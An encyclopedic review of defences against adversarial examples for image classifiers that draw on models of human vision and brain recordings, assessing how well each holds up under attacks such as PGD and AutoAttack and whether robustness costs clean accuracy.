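# Defences against adversarial examples built on models of human perception and cognition, and whether robustness costs accuracy

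## Adversarial examples, two kinds of accuracy and models of the human observer

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers found such inputs for simple spam filters in 2004, and two groups independently worked out how to compute them for neural networks in 2013. One group, led by Christian Szegedy, got an image network to label a truck as an ostrich.

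Many defences followed, and later attacks broke a large share of them. Because these alterations do not fool people, one family of defences gives the classifier a model of the human observer: filters copied from the visual cortex, brain recordings, human judgements, or a theory of how people recognise things. Researchers disagree about whether such a model helps, and about whether any robust classifier must give up some accuracy on ordinary images. Both disagreements depend heavily on how researchers measure robustness.

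### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes a score for each of several categories. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the correct category y loses ground to the others. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the same loss:

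$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. If the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

The size of a change to an image can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images store the brightness of each pixel, in each of three colours, as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every one of those numbers by up to 8, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, and 4/255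 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 also has a usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this allows each value to change by a little over 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One reason to require a threat model, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is that without one no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works. A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks are closer to practice, but white-box attacks test the worst case, and most defences are claimed to withstand white-box attacks.

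The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. PGD takes a small step of size α in that direction, pulls back anything that has left the budget (the operation Π below), and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

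Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2 levels, and the attack on a value of 120 starts from a randomly chosen 117. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, and then stops at 128.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

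Adversarial training is the defence against which researchers measure the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels. In practice, one runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images. With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training at 8/255, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.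 Very small networks trained adversarially learned to give the same answer for every image.

That 45.8% is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack and 50.0% against a seven-step attack. To make such figures comparable, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and, in all but one case, found a lower robust accuracy than the original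 paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that it does not show how far its estimate of robust accuracy is above the true worst case. They also object to testing at a single budget ε. Robust accuracy falls as ε grows, but it can fall faster for one network than another, so their ranking can change. In their tests on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, varying ε moved 17 defences by five or more places in the ranking.

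### Defences that only look robust

PGD and most of the attacks in AutoAttack use gradients to search for adversarial examples. A defence can therefore do well on a test by making the gradients less useful to the attack without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

Simple arithmetic can cause it. Multiply all of a classifier's scores by a large constant and every answer stays the same, because the highest score is still the highest. But the probability that the network computes for its chosen category rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with scores of this sort. It kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack on the usual loss and 40.22% against the full set of four. (Its authors had reported 43.17%, so they at least had not fallen for it.)

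Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the causes into three and found a way round each:

- Some defences contain a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so that any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages over many random draws.
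- Others run a long loop of computation on each input, through which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the loop.

Of nine defences at one leading conference in 2018, seven relied on such effects. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of these effects, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget failing to reduce accuracy to zero. Later researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not rely on such effects. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it is not proof, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

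The remaining test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen published defences it examined, though nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. The new attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, silences all but the most active units in each layer. A tiny change to the input changes which units stay active, so the output jumps and the gradient is useless for guiding an attack. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one network. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and a longer search reduced it to 7.40%. On a different network with the same defence, Tramèr and colleagues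 reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The maintainers of RobustBench partly disagree, holding that a standard attack gives accurate estimates if it is used only on certain kinds of network. On either view, a standard attack may not accurately measure the robustness of an untested defence with an unusual design, and classifiers modelled on human vision often have unusual designs.

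### Blur, noise and unfamiliar images

The word "robust" can also fairly describe a classifier that copes well with blurred photographs, random noise, fog or sketches, even though no attacker is involved. This second use causes a good deal of confusion. Some of these inputs are corruptions of familiar images, while others are cases of distribution shift, a change in the kind of input that the classifier meets after training. The paper that introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard treats common corruptions as a separate task from robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

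A toy case shows how much more an adversarial perturbation can change a classifier's score than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 3,072 times ε times the size of one weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, so it typically shifts the score by only about 55 times ε times the size of one weight, where 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. A classifier could therefore withstand random noise dozens of times larger than an attack that defeats it.

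Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, ran AutoAttack on 144 networks that already had scores on a large battery of tests. One group of tests measured accuracy on various kinds of images, including ordinary, noisy, blurred and stylised ones. The average score on that group explained 19% of the variation in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255, but only about 2% at 1/255, where the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Both budgets are well below the customary 4/255, and the smaller one is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. So a study that finds better performance on noisy or blurred images has not shown resistance to attack, although later papers sometimes cite such studies as if they had.

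### Where a model of the observer can enter

*Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) surveys this field and divides it into brain-inspired networks and cognitive architectures, which are computational models of the whole mind. Grouping defences by where the human model enters the classifier is more useful for judging them, because the point of entry affects how an attacker can respond.

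A defence can include a model of the human observer as a fixed component, meaning that the designer copies a known property of the visual system into the network and does not let training change it. The best-known example is VOneNet, whose first layer imitates V1, the brain's first visual area. Such components often include noise because neurons are noisy, and noise is a known cause of gradient masking.

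A defence can also base its model of the human observer on brain data. Researchers record how a brain responds to a set of images, then add a term to the training loss that penalises the network for representing those images differently from the brain. The recordings usually come from the ventral visual stream, the chain of areas from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) that primates use to recognise objects.

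Defences based on behavioural data or cognitive mechanisms model what people do. One can train a network on soft labels, which spread probability over the categories in proportion to people's answers, such as 80% cat and 20% dog, instead of the single label "cat". One can also borrow a mechanism from psychology, such as a form of memory or a bias in judgement. If human data of either sort shape only the training, the finished classifier is an ordinary network, and standard attacks should work on it as usual.

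A classifier that uses generative inference estimates how probable the image would be under each category and picks the category that makes it most probable, whereas an ordinary network maps the image directly to a category. This is in line with theories that treat perception as reasoning from sensations back to their causes. Some versions run a search for every image, and long loops of this kind are another known cause of masking. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, including a generative classifier.

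### The competing views

There are four main views about these defences, some of them compatible. The first is that a human model brings robustness with little loss of accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni credit brain-inspired methods with higher adversarial robustness and criticise adversarial training because it can harm performance on clean images, though they concede that brain-inspired networks still lag behind conventional ones in overall accuracy. The second view is that robustness always reduces accuracy. NIST describes an "inherent trade-off" between them, and a theorem proves that there is one for one artificial problem. The loss is common in practice. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, and found average losses in clean accuracy of between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the task. The third view is that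 the loss is avoidable. People classify the clean image and the altered one equally well, so an accurate and robust classifier seems possible in principle, and the loss may come from small networks, too little data or poor training methods. The top entry on RobustBench, which trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point below the ordinary network's clean accuracy. The fourth view is that robustness and human-likeness are separate properties, so a network can gain one without the other. Hoak and colleagues provide some of the evidence: across their 144 networks, average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 6% of the variation in robust accuracy, although a few individual tests, especially of how networks process texture, predicted it much better.

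## Human vision built into the network as filters, blur and glances

People withstand adversarial examples without training on them, and something in the eye or the visual cortex may explain part of this. If so, copying it into a network could make the network robust without the drawbacks of adversarial training. It might also help with blur, fog and random noise, because it would not be fitted to any particular attack.

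### VOneNet, a model of the first visual area

Some evidence for this idea comes from a 2020 study by Dapello, Marques and colleagues, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, which compared 30 image networks with recordings from 102 neurons in monkey V1. The better a network's activity predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate the network stayed under very small attacks (correlation 0.85). Adversarially trained networks predicted the responses best, although nobody had trained them to do so.

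Dapello and colleagues then built V1 into a network on purpose. Their VOneNet replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed component, the VOneBlock, which works in three stages:

1. **Filters.** A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges. It responds strongly wherever the image contains an edge or stripes of matching direction and width. The designers drew the directions, widths and sizes at random from the distributions that physiologists have measured in V1, and training does not change them.
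2. **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the block's 512 channels imitate simple cells, which pass on a filter's response if it is positive and otherwise output zero. The other half imitate complex cells. Each of these combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so its output stays high even if the edge shifts a little.
3. **Noise.** A real neuron fires a different number of times on each viewing of the same image, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. The VOneBlock therefore adds random noise that grows with the activity z of each unit:

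$$r = z + \sqrt{z}\; n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The designers scaled z so that its average response to an image is 0.324, the average number of spikes a V1 neuron fires in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise, which stays on after training, has a standard deviation of about 0.57, larger than the average response.

The rest of the network is ordinary and is trained without adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the VOneBlock lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 75.6% to 71.7%, but raised its average accuracy under several PGD attacks from 16.4% to 51.1%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% under the same attacks and had a clean accuracy of only 62.4%. On these figures, the V1 model gave nearly as much robustness as adversarial training and lost less than a third as much clean accuracy. VOneNet also did slightly better than the ordinary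 network on corrupted images (40.0% against 38.8%), while the adversarially trained network did worse (32.3%).

However, the attack budgets were tiny. In the ℓ∞ attacks, they ranged from 1/1020 to 1/255, or from a quarter of a brightness level to one full level per value. Adversarial training had prepared the network it was used on for changes of four levels, so attacks this weak gave that network little chance to show an advantage.

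Dapello and colleagues also removed or altered one part at a time and retrained the network. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Part removed or altered | Under attack | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Filters with fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
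| Filters with coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter settings spread evenly, not as in V1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Most of the robustness depends on the noise. Without it, VOneNet would score about 20% under attack, only four points above the ordinary network. In the last row, filters that matched the monkey data less closely were just as robust under attack, which fits poorly with the biological account. But noise alone does not explain the full gain, since the same noise in an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total gain on attacked and corrupted images. When Dapello and colleagues trained with noise but switched it off for the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in robust accuracy remained. This is their best evidence against gradient masking, because without noise the network has no randomness to mislead the attacker.

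To check further for masking, they averaged ten gradient samples at every PGD step. Accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, and extra steps always made the attack stronger. Hoak and colleagues later had to drop all seven VOneNet models from their study of 144 networks because AutoAttack would not run on them. They blamed altered or masked gradients and suggested that the earlier results may have overestimated VOneNet's robustness. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the failed runs don't measure how robust VOneNet is.

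Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, did get AutoAttack to run on a VOneBlock, in a small CIFAR-10 network with the usual budget of 8/255. The network kept 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 9.5% under 20-step PGD, even though AutoAttack is supposed to be the harder test. The likely reason is the VOneBlock's noise. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), AutoAttack was meant for defences without randomness, and on random ones it did much worse than an attack that averages over many draws. The VOneBlock network narrowly beat Su and Kempe's adversarially trained network under AutoAttack (27.6% to 26.2%) but lost heavily under PGD (9.5% to 31.5%). So the AutoAttack test that Hoak and colleagues could not run might well have overstated VOneNet's robustness.

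Su and Kempe call the VOneBlock's robustness "only slight, though genuine". They then replaced the VOneBlock with random noise and a wavelet transform, a standard mathematical way of splitting an image into patterns of different sizes and directions. This needed no monkey data. The new network reached 20.7% accuracy under the same PGD attack, about twice the VOneBlock's score, and 56.3% on clean images, compared with the VOneBlock's 58.7%. Here too, the noise reduced clean accuracy. Without it, the wavelet network had 76.4% clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

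### Uneven sampling and blur

The retina samples a scene most densely at the fixation point, where the eye is looking, and more sparsely farther away. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, presented at the same conference as VOneNet, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues proposed resampling the image in the same way before classifying it, so that the area around the fixation point takes up more of the new image than it did of the original. The classifier scores a resampled image for each of five fixation points (the four corners and the middle) and averages the scores.

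Unlike most defences, this one raised clean accuracy, from 59.46% to 62.90% on ImageNet. About half of the gain came from taking several views, since averaging over five ordinary crops gave 61.28%. A second version imitated the range of scales at which V1 neurons respond. It took four crops of increasing size around each fixation point, shrank them all to the size of the smallest and fed them to separate branches of the network. This version lowered clean accuracy to 56.32%.

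Neither version used adversarial training. Against PGD, they beat the better of two undefended networks by 0 to 30 points, depending on the attack, at budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255). At larger budgets they made little difference. Most tests used only ten ImageNet categories, which the researchers had picked to look distinct. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better.

The retinal version's benefit seems to come from its uneven sampling, because shrinking and enlarging the image evenly made the network less robust. Vuyyuru and colleagues suspect that uneven sampling pushes the network to learn larger features, which small changes disturb less. Most of their attacks used only five steps, but attacks of up to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly more. They also tested for the usual warning signs of masking and found none.

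*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) describes a later defence, R-Blur, which blurs the periphery instead. R-Blur first adds random noise to the image, then makes one colour copy and one grey copy. It blurs both more heavily the further a pixel lies from the fixation point, and mixes them so that colour also fades with distance from that point. The fixation points are random during training. In use, a second network that predicts where people look picks five, and the classifier averages its scores across them.

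Shah and Raj compared R-Blur on ImageNet with the two earlier defences and with adversarial training, testing each separately. They used AutoAttack's version of PGD, with 25 steps and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.008, or roughly half a brightness level to two levels. The last column averages over these and similar ℓ2 attacks.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
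| Uneven retinal sampling | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur was the most robust of the three biological defences, but it lost slightly more clean accuracy than adversarial training did and had less than half the robust accuracy. Its advantage is on corrupted images. The two earlier defences lost little clean accuracy, as their designers had reported, but they protected the network much less than the original papers might suggest. When Shah and Raj removed parts of R-Blur in a ten-category test, the noise again contributed most, followed by the uneven blur. Blurring the whole image evenly helped very little.

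The R-Blur paper argues that a better choice of fixation point would recover most of the accuracy the method loses on clean images. With the best of 49 fixation points for each image, R-Blur came within two points of the ordinary network. But an image counted as correct if any of the 49 attempts was right, which would raise almost any classifier's score.

Gradient masking is less of a worry here than with some other defences. Shah and Raj used one fixed draw of noise and fixation points chosen in advance, so the attacker faced no randomness. Raising the number of attack steps to 100 or averaging over ten gradient samples barely helped. They also point out that every operation in R-Blur has a usable gradient, but this does not rule out masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end with no biological inspiration that also has a gradient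 throughout. A 50-step PGD attack lowered its accuracy by only a few percent, while an attack that got round the masking succeeded almost every time.

Better support comes from a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. The method classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and calculates how far, in ℓ2 distance, an attacker could move the image without changing the most common answer. By this measure, an R-Blur network trained without noise kept more than half of the accuracy of one trained with noise, so the blur must add some robustness by itself. A network trained on noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur at distances up to 0.5, but on ImageNet it did more than ten points worse at a distance of about 1. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, not to R-Blur as people would normally run it.

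### Several glances at one picture

People also move their eyes around a scene, and what they have already seen affects where they look next. In 2020, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues built a loose version of this in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, without claiming that it was biologically realistic. An ordinary network first turns the picture into a 28 × 28 grid of features. A controller with a memory then sends a query, which is a list of numbers describing what to look for. Grid positions that match the query well get a high weight, and the controller receives the weighted sum of the features. It updates its memory and sends another query, up to 16 times, before giving an answer.

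Unlike the defences above, this network had adversarial training, as did the ordinary ResNet-152 that Zoran and colleagues compared it with, so the effect of the glances is easier to see. They attacked both networks with 1,000 steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. The ordinary network had 70.7% clean and 29.5% robust accuracy. These rose to 72.3% and 34.0% with two glances, 72.5% and 38.0% with four, and 72.5% and 38.7% with sixteen. With a stronger form of adversarial training, sixteen glances raised clean accuracy from 63.6% to 64.6% and robust accuracy from 36.2% to 46.1%. The glances therefore improved both kinds of accuracy, although adversarial training may already have lowered the clean accuracy of both networks.

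Those robust accuracies look high for such a large budget because the attacker had to make the network give one particular wrong answer, chosen at random for each image. It is far easier to cause any wrong answer, such as mistaking one breed of dog for a similar one. Against an attacker who accepted any wrong answer, the sixteen-glance network kept only 9.8% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary network. At 4/255 it kept 46.75%, compared with 39.7%, but a rival training method with no attention mechanism reached 47.0%. The improvement is therefore real but modest. Gradient masking probably does not explain it, since an attack that used no gradients did worse than PGD, though Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may not be the best attack on a network that works in sequence.

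*SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the image from a few glimpses before classifying it, and uses no adversarial training. It divides the image into 16 squares. Each glimpse keeps one square in full and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere, and a separate controller learns to choose the next square. After three glimpses, a network trained on clean images fills in the gaps, much as the brain fills in the blind spot. Any existing classifier can then label the result.

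The attack was again 25-step PGD from AutoAttack, on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the full system scored as follows:

| ResNet-50 with | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| SAFER-AiD, fixed glimpses | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| SAFER-AiD, learned glimpses | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |

Liu and colleagues report almost no loss of clean accuracy with the large classifier ViT-Base, and a somewhat larger loss with ResNet-type networks. If these results held up, they would be the strongest case yet for human-inspired defences, because the system would beat adversarial training at the usual ImageNet budget while losing little clean accuracy.

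There are good reasons to doubt these results. The controller has no usable gradient, so the attack could not take it into account, and Liu and colleagues say that the last row is not a fair test of it. They added the version with fixed glimpses to avoid this problem, but that version still keeps pixels at random, and their main text does not mention averaging over the random choices. The gain also depends heavily on the classifier. With the smaller ResNet-18, the fixed version kept only 6.2% at 4/255. If the system removed the attacker's changes, it should help both classifiers about equally.

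Their gradient-free attacks were too weak to settle the matter. At a budget of 4/255, one of them left six undefended networks with an average accuracy of 46.7%, while PGD reduced the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. An adaptive attack on the whole system would be a much better test.

The same paper retested the earlier defences with ResNet-18. At an attack budget of 1/255, accuracy was 18.0% with R-Blur, 9.0% with the VOneBlock and 0% with uneven retinal sampling. At 2/255 only R-Blur stayed above zero, at 2.7%, and at 4/255 all three were at zero. These results roughly agree with those of Shah and Raj. Without adversarial training, the three defences give some protection against attacks far below the usual budget, but none at the usual budget.

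### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One defence inspired by human vision did seem to work at the full budget. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds on the fact that the eye never sends the brain a single still picture, because it makes tiny involuntary movements and larger ones that bring an object in and out of focus. The paper's classifier therefore receives four versions of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, all with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.

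A second, less biological idea comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, most of its earlier layers still contain dog-like features. They therefore trained every layer to make its own prediction and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers, and finally takes the third-highest resulting score for each category. These steps prevent one very confident layer that the attack has fooled from deciding the answer.

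Their best classifiers combined three such networks. Without adversarial training, these classifiers had clean accuracies of 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Under the version of AutoAttack for random defences, at 8/255, their accuracies were 71.9% and 48.2%. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench at the time had robust accuracies of 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training raised the new defence's robust accuracies to 78.1% and 51.3% but lowered its clean accuracies to 87.0% and 61.2%.

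When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed an image step by step to make their classifier assign it to another category, the changes often looked like that category to a person. This was another encouraging sign, because truly robust networks tend to behave this way. The researchers proposed that any network that does so will usually be robust.

Late in 2024, a team that included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr mistakenly reported that an adaptive attack had cut the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the budget to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255, enough for anyone to see. The team acknowledged the mistake within days. With the budget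 enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100.

Even after correction, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found the defence weak against adaptive attacks. Models trained with the published code reached 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell to 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, much as the original researchers had found, and to 10.9% and 13.6% under adaptive attacks within the correct budget. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues (2017) kept 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images per dataset, and they could not test the largest versions of the defence because the code and models were not public. But the gap of about 50 points between AutoAttack and adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10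 is far too large to be due to chance.

The cause was gradient masking, which came from both the randomness and CrossMax. The layer that supplies the third-highest score keeps changing during the attack, so the gradient is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a simple check would have revealed the problem. They altered the end of the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

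Fort accepts that the defence is weaker than it first seemed, but argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the classifier, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If an attack changes what people see, the classifier is arguably right to change its answer. However, two images and a short list of options are very little evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial changes were recognisable. They also point out that people could interpret the adversarial changes made to attack ME-Net, an earlier defence, yet it had little robustness against adaptive attacks.

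## Networks trained to match brain recordings

VOneNet, R-Blur and similar defences use features of biological vision that their designers chose and built in by hand. Training a network to match brain recordings avoids having to choose. If something in how the brain represents pictures makes people hard to fool, the network might acquire it even though nobody can say what it is.

Gradient masking is also less of a concern, because the recordings affect only the training. The main doubts are about the size of the attacks and whether the brain data add anything that other data would not.

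### A second loss for the brain

The training minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{brain}}(\theta)$$

L_class is the usual classification loss. L_brain measures the mismatch between part of the network and the recordings, and the weight α sets how much that mismatch counts. Training is ordinary when α is 0, but a very large α would make the network imitate the brain and classify badly.

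Measuring the mismatch takes some care, because a layer of 512 units and a recording from 168 neurons have no natural one-to-one pairing. One solution is a neural head, a small extra layer that turns the network's activity into a predicted brain response. The loss is then the average squared error of the prediction:

$$L_{\text{brain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| h(z_i) - r_i \big\|^2$$

Here z_i is the network's internal representation of picture i, h is the neural head, and r_i is the brain's response to the same picture. The designers remove the head after training.

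The alternative is to measure how similar the responses to each pair of pictures are, and compare these similarities between the brain and the network. The number of neurons or units then doesn't matter. Suppose the pictures show two dogs and a truck. In the brain, the responses to the two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, and each dog has a similarity of 0.1 with the truck. In the network, the two dogs have a similarity of 0.4, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with the truck. The sum of the squared differences is 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.48. Training reduces this sum by making the network's responses to the two dogs more similar to each other and less similar to its response to the truck.

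Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used this second method with recordings from thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Because the responses were noisy, they first trained a model to predict them, then used its cleaner predictions to compute similarities for millions of pairs of pictures. The resulting networks were as accurate as ordinary ones on clean pictures, performed much better on noisy pictures and were less vulnerable to attack. It was unclear what the networks had learned from the mice, which have blurry eyesight and are a poor model of human object recognition.

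### Recordings from monkeys

Macaque vision is much closer to human vision. Some of the researchers behind VOneNet studied the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral visual stream, because activity there predicts very well which objects a primate will recognise. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from IT in six macaques. They used CORnet-S, a network whose layers form blocks meant to correspond to the areas of the ventral stream. They trained it with recordings from three of the animals and tested it against recordings from the other three, to check that what it had learned about IT applied to other macaques.

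To measure the mismatch, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a refined version of the comparison between pairs of pictures. Let K_ij be the similarity of the network's responses to pictures i and j, and M_ij the similarity of the brain's responses, after subtracting each unit's average. In its simplest form,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}^2}}$$

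CKA is 1 when the two tables of similarities match apart from an overall scale factor, and 0 when they have nothing in common. The training raised CKA while continuing to teach the network to classify. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks on random numbers and on shuffled recordings, which paired each picture with the response to a different one.

Across these and other training conditions, the networks most like IT also made the most human-like errors, tending to fail on the pictures that people found hard. Robustness also rose, with no loss of clean accuracy. Dapello and colleagues found that both benefits extended to pictures in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the training recordings. The network may have learned how IT represents the kinds of object in the recordings rather than a general way of seeing.

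The researchers plotted robustness against an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/1020, a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. The result supports the claim that matching IT makes a network less sensitive to extremely small changes, but it does not show that any of the gain remains at 4/255. As with VOneNet, the attack is also too weak for a fair comparison with adversarial training.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that monkey neurons are themselves sensitive to adversarial attack, which also limits what the network could learn from IT.

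### Monkey V1 and the problem of noise

Other groups have used V1, at the opposite end of the stream. In *Towards Robust Vision by Multi-Task Learning on Monkey Visual Cortex*, Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-19, an older image network, to classify small photographs and to predict the firing of monkey V1 neurons. According to the summary in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the network became more robust to 9 of 14 kinds of image corruption, and the benefit grew steadily as training included more neural data. The network was also more sensitive to the parts of a picture that stand out. These tests used image corruptions rather than adversarial attacks, so they don't allow a comparison with adversarial training.

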